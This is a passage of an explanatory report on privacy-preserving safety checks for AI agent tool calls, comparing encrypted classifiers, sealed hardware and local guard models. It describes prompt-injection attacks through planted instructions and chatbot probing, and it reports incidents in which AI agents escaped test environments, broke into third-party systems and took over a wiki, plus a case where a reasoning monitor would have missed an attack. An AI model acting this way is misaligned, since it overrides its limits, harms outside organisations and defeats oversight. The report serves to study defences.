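Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe calls the check blocked, $FP$ the number of safe calls it blocked, and $FN$ the number of unsafe calls it missed. A perfect check scores 1. On this set, a check that blocked every call would score 0.60.

SealCall scored 0.840 and wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe calls. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 83% of unsafe calls. It scored higher on AgentDojo (0.888) than on AgentHarm (0.745).

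Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input number a weight and adds up the results, did better still, scoring 0.913 on the same inputs. A service can also run it on encrypted data, and in the researchers' timing test it took 0.043 seconds per score, compared with 0.176 for SealCall. SealCall lets the user's side look up which unsafe example a blocked call most resembles, which a single score can't provide. But a service that wanted the most accurate verdicts would do better to use logistic regression in the same framework.

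The researchers also tried a stricter threshold, set to block no more than 10% of safe calls in a separate sample. At this threshold, SealCall scored 0.812, while a logistic regression based on the tool's name scored 0.846. A check can therefore do well on this benchmark without understanding the user's request, which casts doubt on what all these scores measure.

The researchers tested that understanding with 80 small invented scenarios. Each had a safe case and an unsafe case, both worded two ways, so a check had to make four decisions. Within a scenario, the proposed call and the history stayed the same, and only the permission changed, such as the approved recipient or the purpose. None of the methods they tried, including SealCall and logistic regression, got all four decisions right in any scenario. Random guessing would have done so in about five. The methods apparently gave the safe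 and unsafe cases the same verdict nearly every time.

The scenarios are artificial and use only two sentence patterns. A program written for those patterns got every scenario right, so the text did contain the necessary information. This is the most important result for the clinic user, because "send the letter" and "only draft the letter" differ in just this way.

SealCall might still stop the letter because it resembles other unsafe emails, but it would then probably stop many legitimate emails too. With the stricter threshold, it caught 89.6% of unsafe calls to tools that send things and blocked 26% of the safe ones.

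### What the encryption costs and leaves exposed

Each encrypted score took 0.176 seconds on average, using 16 unsafe examples and 256 numbers per vector on one thread of a laptop processor. Including preparation, a check took 0.663 seconds on average. Most of that, 0.485 seconds, was spent turning the text into an embedding on the user's side, before any encryption.

The slowest 5% of checks took more than 1.158 seconds, even without network time. Under Copilot Studio's default one-second limit, at least one check in 20 would come too late to stop the action. If the clock started only when the encrypted scoring began, 95% of checks would finish within 0.192 seconds, leaving about 0.8 seconds for the network. SealCall blocks a call when the answer is late, so under its own rules a slow check would hold up the agent without leaving it unprotected.

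Each check sends 0.33 megabytes and receives 0.13. If the clinic task needed a dozen checks, it would use about 5.5 megabytes.

The service can't read the request, the letter or the verdict, so the check adds almost no exposure of their contents. The service can still see how many checks arrive and when. A malicious service could also return a properly encrypted but false score, and a falsely low score would let an unsafe call through. To detect this, the controller would need proof that the service calculated the score correctly, which SealCall doesn't include.

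SealCall is small enough that the service may not need to do the calculation at all. Its 16 examples, each made of 256 numbers, would fit in a file of about 16 kilobytes. Once the controller has prepared the vector, scoring it locally without encryption takes about 19 microseconds, roughly 9,000 times faster than the encrypted version. A service might want to keep its examples secret, but the researchers acknowledge that whoever runs the controller can work them out from the scores. The service could therefore send the examples to the user, as it would a local blocklist, and lose little.

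Encryption would be more useful for a model that was too large or too valuable to hand over, but computing time rises quickly with the model's complexity. A support vector machine, a more complex method that compared each call with 399 examples, took 15.3 seconds per score. A language model with four billion parameters does billions of multiplications for each word it reads, while a whole SealCall score takes 4,096.

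### Reading the action inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this overhead because the processor works on unencrypted data inside it, so a service can run a large language model there.

WhatsApp's Private Processing already summarises unread messages and suggests wording for millions of people without showing their messages to the service. It uses the same AMD technology as Messenger's link check, along with Nvidia graphics processors. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta extended it in May 2026 to private conversations with its AI assistant. Private Processing does not check agents' actions, but a private classifier for tool calls would need the same arrangement.

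Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes how a phone uses attestation to check the TEE before it sends any messages:

1. When the server starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the first software to load. Each layer of software then checks the next, up to the program that handles the messages.

2. The phone connects through a relay and sends a fresh random number.

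3. Software inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.

4. The AMD chip signs a report that covers the software's hash, the new public key and the phone's random number.

5. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It checks that the random number is its own and that the chip has recent enough security updates. It also checks that Cloudflare, which keeps an independent log of Meta's releases, has recorded this version of the software.

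6. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts its request so that only this TEE can read it.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. According to Meta, the TEE keeps no messages after the session ends.

In any private classifier, the amount of data moving between programs could reveal a verdict. Meta also designed its system to hide those amounts from its own staff.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe or accurate, so somebody has to inspect it. Meta says it will give the programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. A checking service might want the same arrangement, because it could keep its detection rules from attackers and still prove that it hadn't secretly swapped its classifier, but the user would have to trust that the classifier was accurate.

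The user also has to trust AMD and Nvidia, because Meta treats attacks that need their cooperation as out of scope. The memory on the Nvidia processors is not encrypted, and Meta relies on it being hard to tap. Meta also makes the app that verifies the report.

Information can also leave the TEE by design. If the assistant needs to search the web, it writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form, without the user's identity. A safety classifier that looked up the recipient of an email would disclose the name in the same way.

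### What auditors found before launch

Outside reviews of Private Processing show how easily such a system can have security flaws. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed it for 12 weeks and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). The issues included ways that changes of encryption keys could have identified users despite the relay. NCC Group (2025) assessed the message-summary service separately.

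Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes some of the most serious flaws. The software's hash did not cover certain configuration files, so a malicious insider could have run harmful code while the attestation still looked valid. The phone also relied on the chip's own information about its security updates, which a compromised chip could have faked. The attestation reports did not yet include the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely and collected messages from anyone who connected.

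Meta fixed all three flaws before launch. Of the 28 issues, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws came from the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A checking service without Meta's budget may struggle to find and fix as many flaws.

### Physical attacks on sealed hardware

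In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device attached to a server's memory:

| Attack | Researchers | Memory | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Broke the protection of Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | DDR4 | Broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Mainly Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR5 | Extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current designs |

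The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build its device for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the core of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Both conditions are hard for an outsider to meet, but the company that owns the server already meets them.

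TEE.fail is the most damaging because it undermines attestation itself. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that trust in a fully updated Intel server's attestation reports ultimately depends on. With that key, they could sign false reports for machines that had no protection. If the clinic user's software relied on such a report, it would send the letter to a computer whose owner could read it. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI programs outside any TEE. They extracted a signing key from a program inside the sealed area on AMD's newest server chips, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks.

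These chips are vulnerable because they encrypt the same data in the same way each time, so patterns in the encrypted memory can reveal its contents. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it can't change this on existing chips with an update.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to treat the attack as a flaw. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigations. SecurityWeek described both companies as apparently unconcerned about Battering RAM too.

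Their position makes sense if a TEE is meant to protect a cloud customer from hackers elsewhere on the internet. It is less reassuring if the TEE is meant to keep out the owner of the machine. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. A checking service that runs a TEE in its own data centre has the same problem, since its users must trust the service to physically secure the hardware that is meant to keep it from seeing their data.

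One defence is to accept attestation only from particular chips in buildings known to be secure. Meta added controls on which processors its system trusts after Trail of Bits raised the issue, and it now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the external log. This should prevent outsiders from using their own compromised server to impersonate Private Processing. It doesn't stop someone inside Meta's data centres from tampering with a machine, but the relay and anonymous credentials make it hard to direct a chosen person's messages there. The insider would have to tamper with many machines or settle for the messages of whoever happened to connect.

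### Running a guard model locally

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text or actions are safe. If it runs on the user's computer, the check sends no data to anyone. If the agent runs on its operator's servers, the guard can run there too, and the operator learns nothing new.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with four billion parameters to check each tool call before it runs. The model reads the user's request, the available tools, the history and the proposed call, then writes a short explanation and a verdict. The training data paired unsafe actions with safe alternatives that followed the same history, to teach the model to judge the action instead of reacting to suspicious surroundings.

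The researchers compared StepGuard with other models on tool calls from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The table gives their F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models except GPT-5.4 are open for anyone to download.

| Model | Parameters | AgentDojo (planted instructions) | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 0.930 | 0.752 | 0.841 |
| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.799 |
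| ShieldAgent | 7 billion | 0.612 | 0.698 | 0.655 |
| AgentDoG | 4 billion | 0.556 | 0.666 | 0.611 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.261 | 0.823 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.000 | 0.773 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3.5 (general-purpose) | 397 billion | 0.913 | 0.775 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | Not public | 0.903 | 0.764 | 0.833 |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which filter harmful content, recognise harmful requests well but miss most attacks through planted instructions, probably because an instruction to forward a file contains nothing offensive. Qwen3Guard judged 71% of the AgentDojo calls correctly but caught almost none of the unsafe ones, so accuracy alone can mislead. AgentDoG, by contrast, caught nearly all the unsafe calls but let through only 26.5% of the safe ones.

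On average, StepGuard does about as well as a general-purpose model a hundred times its size, so an operator may not need an outside company's large model to judge tool calls of this kind.

Luo and colleagues compared StepGuard with SealCall on 416 calls that both systems judged. StepGuard scored 0.882 and SealCall 0.837. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.411. StepGuard may have had an unfair advantage if it had trained on similar tasks, though Zheng and colleagues compared their training instructions with these benchmarks and found no near-copies. StepGuard was also at a disadvantage because Luo and colleagues ran a compressed version and lacked full descriptions of the tools. On this evidence, a user who can run StepGuard gets better verdicts than SealCall's without disclosing anything to a service.

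Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on working agents. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks (66.7%, down from 73.3%). The largest drop in harmless tasks completed was on AgentHarm, from 70.9% to 52.8%, while the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4.

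StepGuard's mistakes suggest that the clinic letter would be difficult for it too. Of the 307 false alarms the researchers examined, 44% involved a legitimate use of a sensitive tool, so StepGuard might flag a letter about medical leave that the user had asked the agent to send. Of the 268 unsafe cases it missed, 17.5% were violations of authorisation or privacy, which would include sending a letter the user wanted only as a draft. Luo and colleagues did not run StepGuard on their 80 scenarios with changed permissions, so there is no direct measure of how well it distinguishes authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

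### What a local guard costs

A model with four billion parameters takes up about eight gigabytes at full precision, or around 2.5 gigabytes in a compressed form like the one Luo and colleagues tested. A recent laptop can hold that, but it would be hard to run on many phones alongside other apps.

Speed may be a larger obstacle. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call when Zheng and colleagues ran it with software designed for servers. This added about 2.5 seconds to the average AgentDojo task, or 7% of its total time. StepGuard writes about 196 tokens (words or parts of words) for each verdict, so an ordinary laptop that produced 30 tokens a second would need more than six seconds per verdict. That would add over a minute to the clinic task if each of a dozen calls needed a check. The delay is much less of a problem for an operator that already runs its agents on powerful servers.

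Updating the model is also harder than updating a blocklist, where the service only has to add an entry. Someone has to collect examples of new attacks, retrain the model and send out a new version, which may be gigabytes in size. The training itself takes little computing time. StepGuard needed a total of about eight processor-hours, split across four high-end Nvidia processors. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful requests, its F1 score on AgentHarm rose by 7.8 points out of 100 and its score on AgentDojo barely changed.

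A guard may also need fewer updates than a blocklist because it can recognise kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. The researchers trained one version on only two of eight sources of risk. It judged 74.9% of cases from the other six correctly, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the model before this training.

The remaining drawback is that attackers can download an open guard too. They can test attacks on their own copy as often as they like, and no service could detect or limit the failed attempts. An operator that trained its own guard and kept it on its own servers would avoid giving attackers a copy, but a guard that runs on users' devices is available to anyone who installs the software. Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapt to it, so its scores may overstate how well it would work in wide use.

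## What oversight loses when the checking service sees less

If a guard model on the clinic user's own computer stops an attack, no outside company learns about it, so nobody can use it to protect other people. Comparisons of accuracy and speed leave out this loss, which is one of two arguments for letting checking services read what they check. The other is that they can reach better verdicts when they see more.

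### Does a good verdict cost privacy?

The argument about verdicts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge an action well, a service needs its context, such as what the user asked for and where each detail came from.
2. The context reveals what the user is trying to do.
3. Good oversight by an outside service therefore costs the user privacy.

The first premise doesn't apply to lookups, since a service can check a clinic's hostname against a blocklist without receiving any of the conversation. It is more convincing for whole actions. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who hides instructions in a shared document. When an agent summarises the document, it follows the instructions, opens a sensitive file that the employee has no right to read, and tries to email the file's contents to an outside address. The agent has permission for every step. A service that receives the results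 of earlier steps could detect that the email contains a file nobody had asked for. But Microsoft doesn't explain what information revealed the attack, and a lookup of the recipient's domain might have been enough to catch it.

More context can also make a verdict worse. During a security test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website, while its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. Anthropic later found that a new monitor that reads such reasoning would have missed the attack, because it too would have accepted that the internet was simulated. When separate copies of the model saw each tool result without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Giving a checker more context therefore doesn't always help, but for the clinic letter it does need the user's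 request.

The second premise holds even when a check includes very little context. Jeong and colleagues could often guess the general goal of a research task from only the domains an agent visited.

Even so, the conclusion also requires that the service doesn't already have the context and can't use it without reading it. A model provider that checks its own customers' agents already has the user's request. The check can also run on the operator's own servers or in sealed hardware. Alternatively, the service can score an encrypted action, although SealCall couldn't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones when only the permission changed.

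The argument is therefore strongest when an outside company with no other role judges actions for someone who can't run a guard model, such as a person whose agent runs on a phone. It is weak for an operator with its own servers, because that operator can run a guard like StepGuard itself.

### What a service can't do with queries it can't read

The second argument is about what happens after the verdict:

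1. A service that can't read its queries can't discover new threats, connect weak signals from different sessions or users, investigate incidents afterwards, or explain its verdicts.
2. Good oversight depends on these abilities.
3. Hiding the queries therefore makes oversight worse, including for people other than the user.

Making private checks more accurate doesn't answer this argument, because the loss affects later checks and other users. How serious the loss is depends partly on whom the check is meant to stop. A local check can protect the clinic user, who wants protection from hidden instructions on web pages and so has good reason to run the check without tampering with it. But a criminal who uses an agent to break into companies would switch the check off, so it can't protect anyone from a user who controls the software.

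### New threats and Chrome's two levels of protection

Chrome's Safe Browsing settings illustrate the loss. In Standard protection, according to Google, the real-time check can only catch sites already confirmed to be unsafe. Enhanced protection uses more information and machine-learning models, so it can also catch sites that are too new to have been confirmed or that show Google's scanners a harmless version. According to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*, Enhanced protection warns users about dangers, "even ones Google didn't previously know about".

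The difference comes from what each level sends. If Google has never encountered a phishing page that appeared five minutes ago, the page's hash prefix matches nothing on the list, and Google can't turn the prefix back into an address. Even if a thousand people open the page and their browsers send the prefix through the relay, Google has nothing to inspect. Under Enhanced protection, Google receives the address and a small sample of the page, so it can use its models to evaluate the page itself.

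With Enhanced protection, Chrome sends Google information about the user's extensions and system as well as addresses. If the user is signed in, Google also links data across their account. For example, if it finds phishing attempts in someone's Gmail, it increases their protection when they open websites. This requires Google to know who is browsing, which the relay in Standard protection is meant to prevent.

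Google's statement is about the real-time lookup, but Standard protection has other ways to find unknown threats. For example, Chrome looks for signs of phishing on the page and sends Google a small set of visual features to compare with known dangerous sites. Even so, the extra data seems to help. Google reported on its security blog in 2021 that people with Enhanced protection were successfully phished about 35% less, and in 2025 that Enhanced protection kept users twice as safe from phishing and scams as Standard protection. The 2021 figure predates the real-time checks that Standard protection gained in 2024.

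A service may not need everyone's data to discover new threats. If one person who shares full web addresses visits a phishing page, the service can add that page to the list that protects everyone else. This works for attacks that reach many people, but it works badly for hidden text that an attacker wrote for one company's agent, because that text may never reach anyone who shares data.

### Signals spread over many requests

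A service can detect some attacks only by looking at several requests together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a separate conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question on its own could come from an honest security worker.

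Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Security teams can make their strongest case for retaining data with examples like the campaign Anthropic documented in September, which Pogorelec (2026) cites in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The campaign targeted roughly 50 organisations, and an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

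With less context, a checking service can also miss attacks on an organisation's own agent. Microsoft describes an attacker who sends a public support chatbot a series of careful questions to find out which tools and customer records the chatbot can reach. Microsoft's product detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. A service that received only the last call, a search of the customer records, could easily classify it as ordinary support work.

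Linking requests to detect suspicious sequences conflicts with unlinkability. The analysis that links a question about a software flaw to one about remote access would also link requests involving three clinics to one involving an employer. Linking can't be limited to suspicious sequences, because identifying them requires linking requests first. But a system can restrict who or what does the linking and where the results go.

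### Incidents found in old records

In 2026 it came to light that agents run by Anthropic and OpenAI had interfered with other people's systems months earlier. The incidents are often treated as evidence for keeping records, so it matters which records brought them to light:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Record that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 or later | July 2026 | Anthropic's stored transcripts of security tests |
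| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | Stored transcripts that the July search had missed |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | September 2026 | The wiki's own edit history |

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. It examined 141,006 runs and found the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

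The July review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. After the fourth incident turned up, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Without stored transcripts, Anthropic would probably never have learned of these break-ins. Keeping them for only thirty days would not have been enough, since the January transcript was about seven months old when Anthropic found it.

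But the transcripts came from Anthropic's tests of its own models, not from customers, so the company could keep them indefinitely without learning anything about the clinic user. The incidents therefore support storing test records for a long time, but only indirectly support storing customers' conversations.

They also show that records don't help until somebody looks at them. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts during tests before the tool call runs. Anthropic also found that the auto-mode classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two of the first three incidents. Those checks assess an action when it happens, so they need much less history than an investigation does.

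SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. The public learned what happened through the damaged site's own records. OpenAI had the information but didn't publish it, so more visibility for the company would not have fixed this failure.

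The lesson for regulators in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, and finding out is expensive. A checking service that can't read its queries may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Private checks would then weaken reporting duties unless those duties also applied to the operator, who can read the agent's actions.

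### Explaining a verdict

The claim that a private service can't explain its verdicts is the weakest part of the second argument, because the user's side can keep the explanation. In a system that OpenAI is introducing for business customers, the customer receives the whole alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a customer who thinks the verdict is wrong can send OpenAI the relevant content. Copilot Studio creates an audit log of every exchange with an outside checking service, and Microsoft says administrators can use the log to evaluate the service's performance.

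Appeals of this kind expose only the disputed content, but they depend on people bothering to appeal. If the clinic user's agent finds another way to finish the task after a wrong verdict, nobody may report the mistake, and the service will probably repeat it. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on private safety systems and rejects the idea that safety requires broad access to user data, but concedes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that appeals and incidents are among the unsolved challenges for these systems.

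### Why the records are a risk themselves

Privacy advocates' strongest argument is about what can happen to data after a company collects it for a good reason. OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT users, who had no part in the case.

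According to OpenAI's statement *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The dispute over existing ones continued, and in November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing such details offers limited protection. Sánchez and colleagues showed this by re-identifying people from search records that Google had anonymised.

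The order did not affect business customers who used OpenAI's models under a zero-retention agreement, because there was nothing to preserve. A court order can override a promise to delete data later, but neither courts nor thieves can obtain past queries from a service that never received or kept them.

Security companies can lose their customers' records too. In 2023, attackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Okta reported that the attackers obtained files that 134 customers had uploaded to get technical help, and used login tokens from some of those files to take over sessions at five of the customers. A service that stores tool calls from thousands of agents would hold more revealing material, including letters like the clinic user's.

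These risks come from keeping data, but a service only has to read data to reach a verdict. It can use the full context and then delete it. OpenAI, for example, keeps no content from its moderation interface, which classifies text and images as harmful or harmless. The user still has to trust that the service deletes the data, and the service can't investigate later.

### How long companies keep data for safety

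Current rules differ both between companies and between models from the same company:

| Arrangement | What the company keeps | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for developers | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or responses | Images that may show child sexual abuse, and features that need stored data |
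| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, which staff may read | Applies only to particular customers and models, after written notice |
| Anthropic, strongest models | Prompts and responses, for at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal reasons, and temporary zero retention for some businesses |

The last row applies to the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2, which the company added in November 2026. The rule holds on every cloud that offers them. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic conceded that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Older models can still run without retention. A business that builds an agent on Anthropic's best model therefore accepts more data storage than one that uses a weaker model, unless it qualifies for an exception.

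Zero retention also covers less than its name suggests. OpenAI's `/v1/agents` interface isn't eligible for it and keeps the data an agent needs until somebody deletes it, although developers can build agents on another interface that is eligible. OpenAI also warns that outside tool servers follow their own retention policies. An outside checking service would too, so a clinic user could leave a complete record with that service even if the model provider kept nothing.

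European law supports both privacy and oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purposes. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) object that companies tend to define those purposes broadly, with phrases like "improving services". They propose tying the limit to the task the user authorised. Under such a rule, it would be hard for CrowdStrike to justify logging conversation history that it doesn't use in its verdicts. But Kochar and colleagues also accept that regulators and the organisations that run agents need to see which agent acted, and for whom, to assign responsibility.

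The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

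The two laws conflict less than they seem to. An agent that compares clinics and drafts a letter probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but one that screens job applicants would be. The Act requires a log of events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system, but the log need not include the full text of every message. An operator could record that its agent saved a draft at a certain time and that a check approved it, without storing the letter.

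### Sending more only when something looks wrong

Chrome's Standard protection sends a little data by default and more when it detects suspicious behaviour. An agent's software could similarly use a local guard to approve most actions and send only doubtful ones to an outside service.

The benefit depends on how often the guard is wrong. SealCall, for example, wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe calls. If a local guard had the same error rate, and its errors were independent, the chance that it would send at least one of the clinic task's dozen harmless calls to the service would be

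$$1-(1-0.112)^{12}\approx 0.76$$

Bringing this down to one task in ten would require the guard to misjudge no more than 0.9% of safe calls. StepGuard's false alarms often involved legitimate uses of sensitive tools, so the calls sent to the service would tend to be the private ones, such as the letter. An attacker could also cause disclosures by making harmless actions look suspicious.

### Studying groups instead of individuals

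A service can also look for patterns without showing its staff individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic uses. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and describes each remaining group for analysts. The clinic user might appear only as part of a group about comparing the prices of medical treatments.

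Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated misuse, including a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did. This is direct evidence that a company can combine weak signals without having people read everyone's messages.

Clio protects users from curious staff more than from the company. Software still reads every conversation, so Clio couldn't work on queries that the service can't decrypt. Anthropic also had to trace the spam to particular accounts before it could remove those accounts. Dropping small groups hides rare events, too. An attack on one company's agent, or one agent breaking into a database, would probably not form a group large enough to appear.

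### Letting the customer hold the log

Providers can make their strongest case with systems that leave the records with the customer. OpenAI previewed one, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards soon afterwards. Pogorelec reported in November that Anthropic's version had entered public beta. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses go into storage that the customer rents from a cloud company and encrypts with its own keys.
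2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a report, called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's own security team reads the report and investigates. Neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations.

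On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company also runs the monitoring, and the data stays within its systems. A customer that chose one of those clouds to keep its prompts from other companies would still have that protection.

This design addresses much of the second argument. It preserves records for investigation, connects requests across sessions and lets someone explain an alert. Banks and hospitals also have staff who are legally allowed to read the material, while an outside company's reviewers may not be.

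Sending alerts to the customer works better for some threats than others. A company whose credentials have been stolen will act on the alert, but a customer that is misusing the model would receive the warning about its own behaviour. OpenAI's version partly addresses this because OpenAI also receives a signal about the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act. A campaign that uses accounts at 50 different organisations could also look minor in each organisation's log, unless the provider can compare the signals from all of them.

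The customer may also be someone other than the user. If the clinic user's employer supplied the agent, the employer would hold the log and could read the request, as it could with CrowdStrike's product. Kochar and colleagues propose controls for the people who use agents, and treat human review of conversations as a separate practice that users should be able to limit.

People with personal accounts can't use either scheme, since both are for organisations. The nearest equivalent is a log on their own machine. Anthropic notes that Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume the session. After an incident, the clinic user could read the transcript or share it with an investigator. But Claude Code stores it as plain text, so anyone else who can open the user's files can read it.
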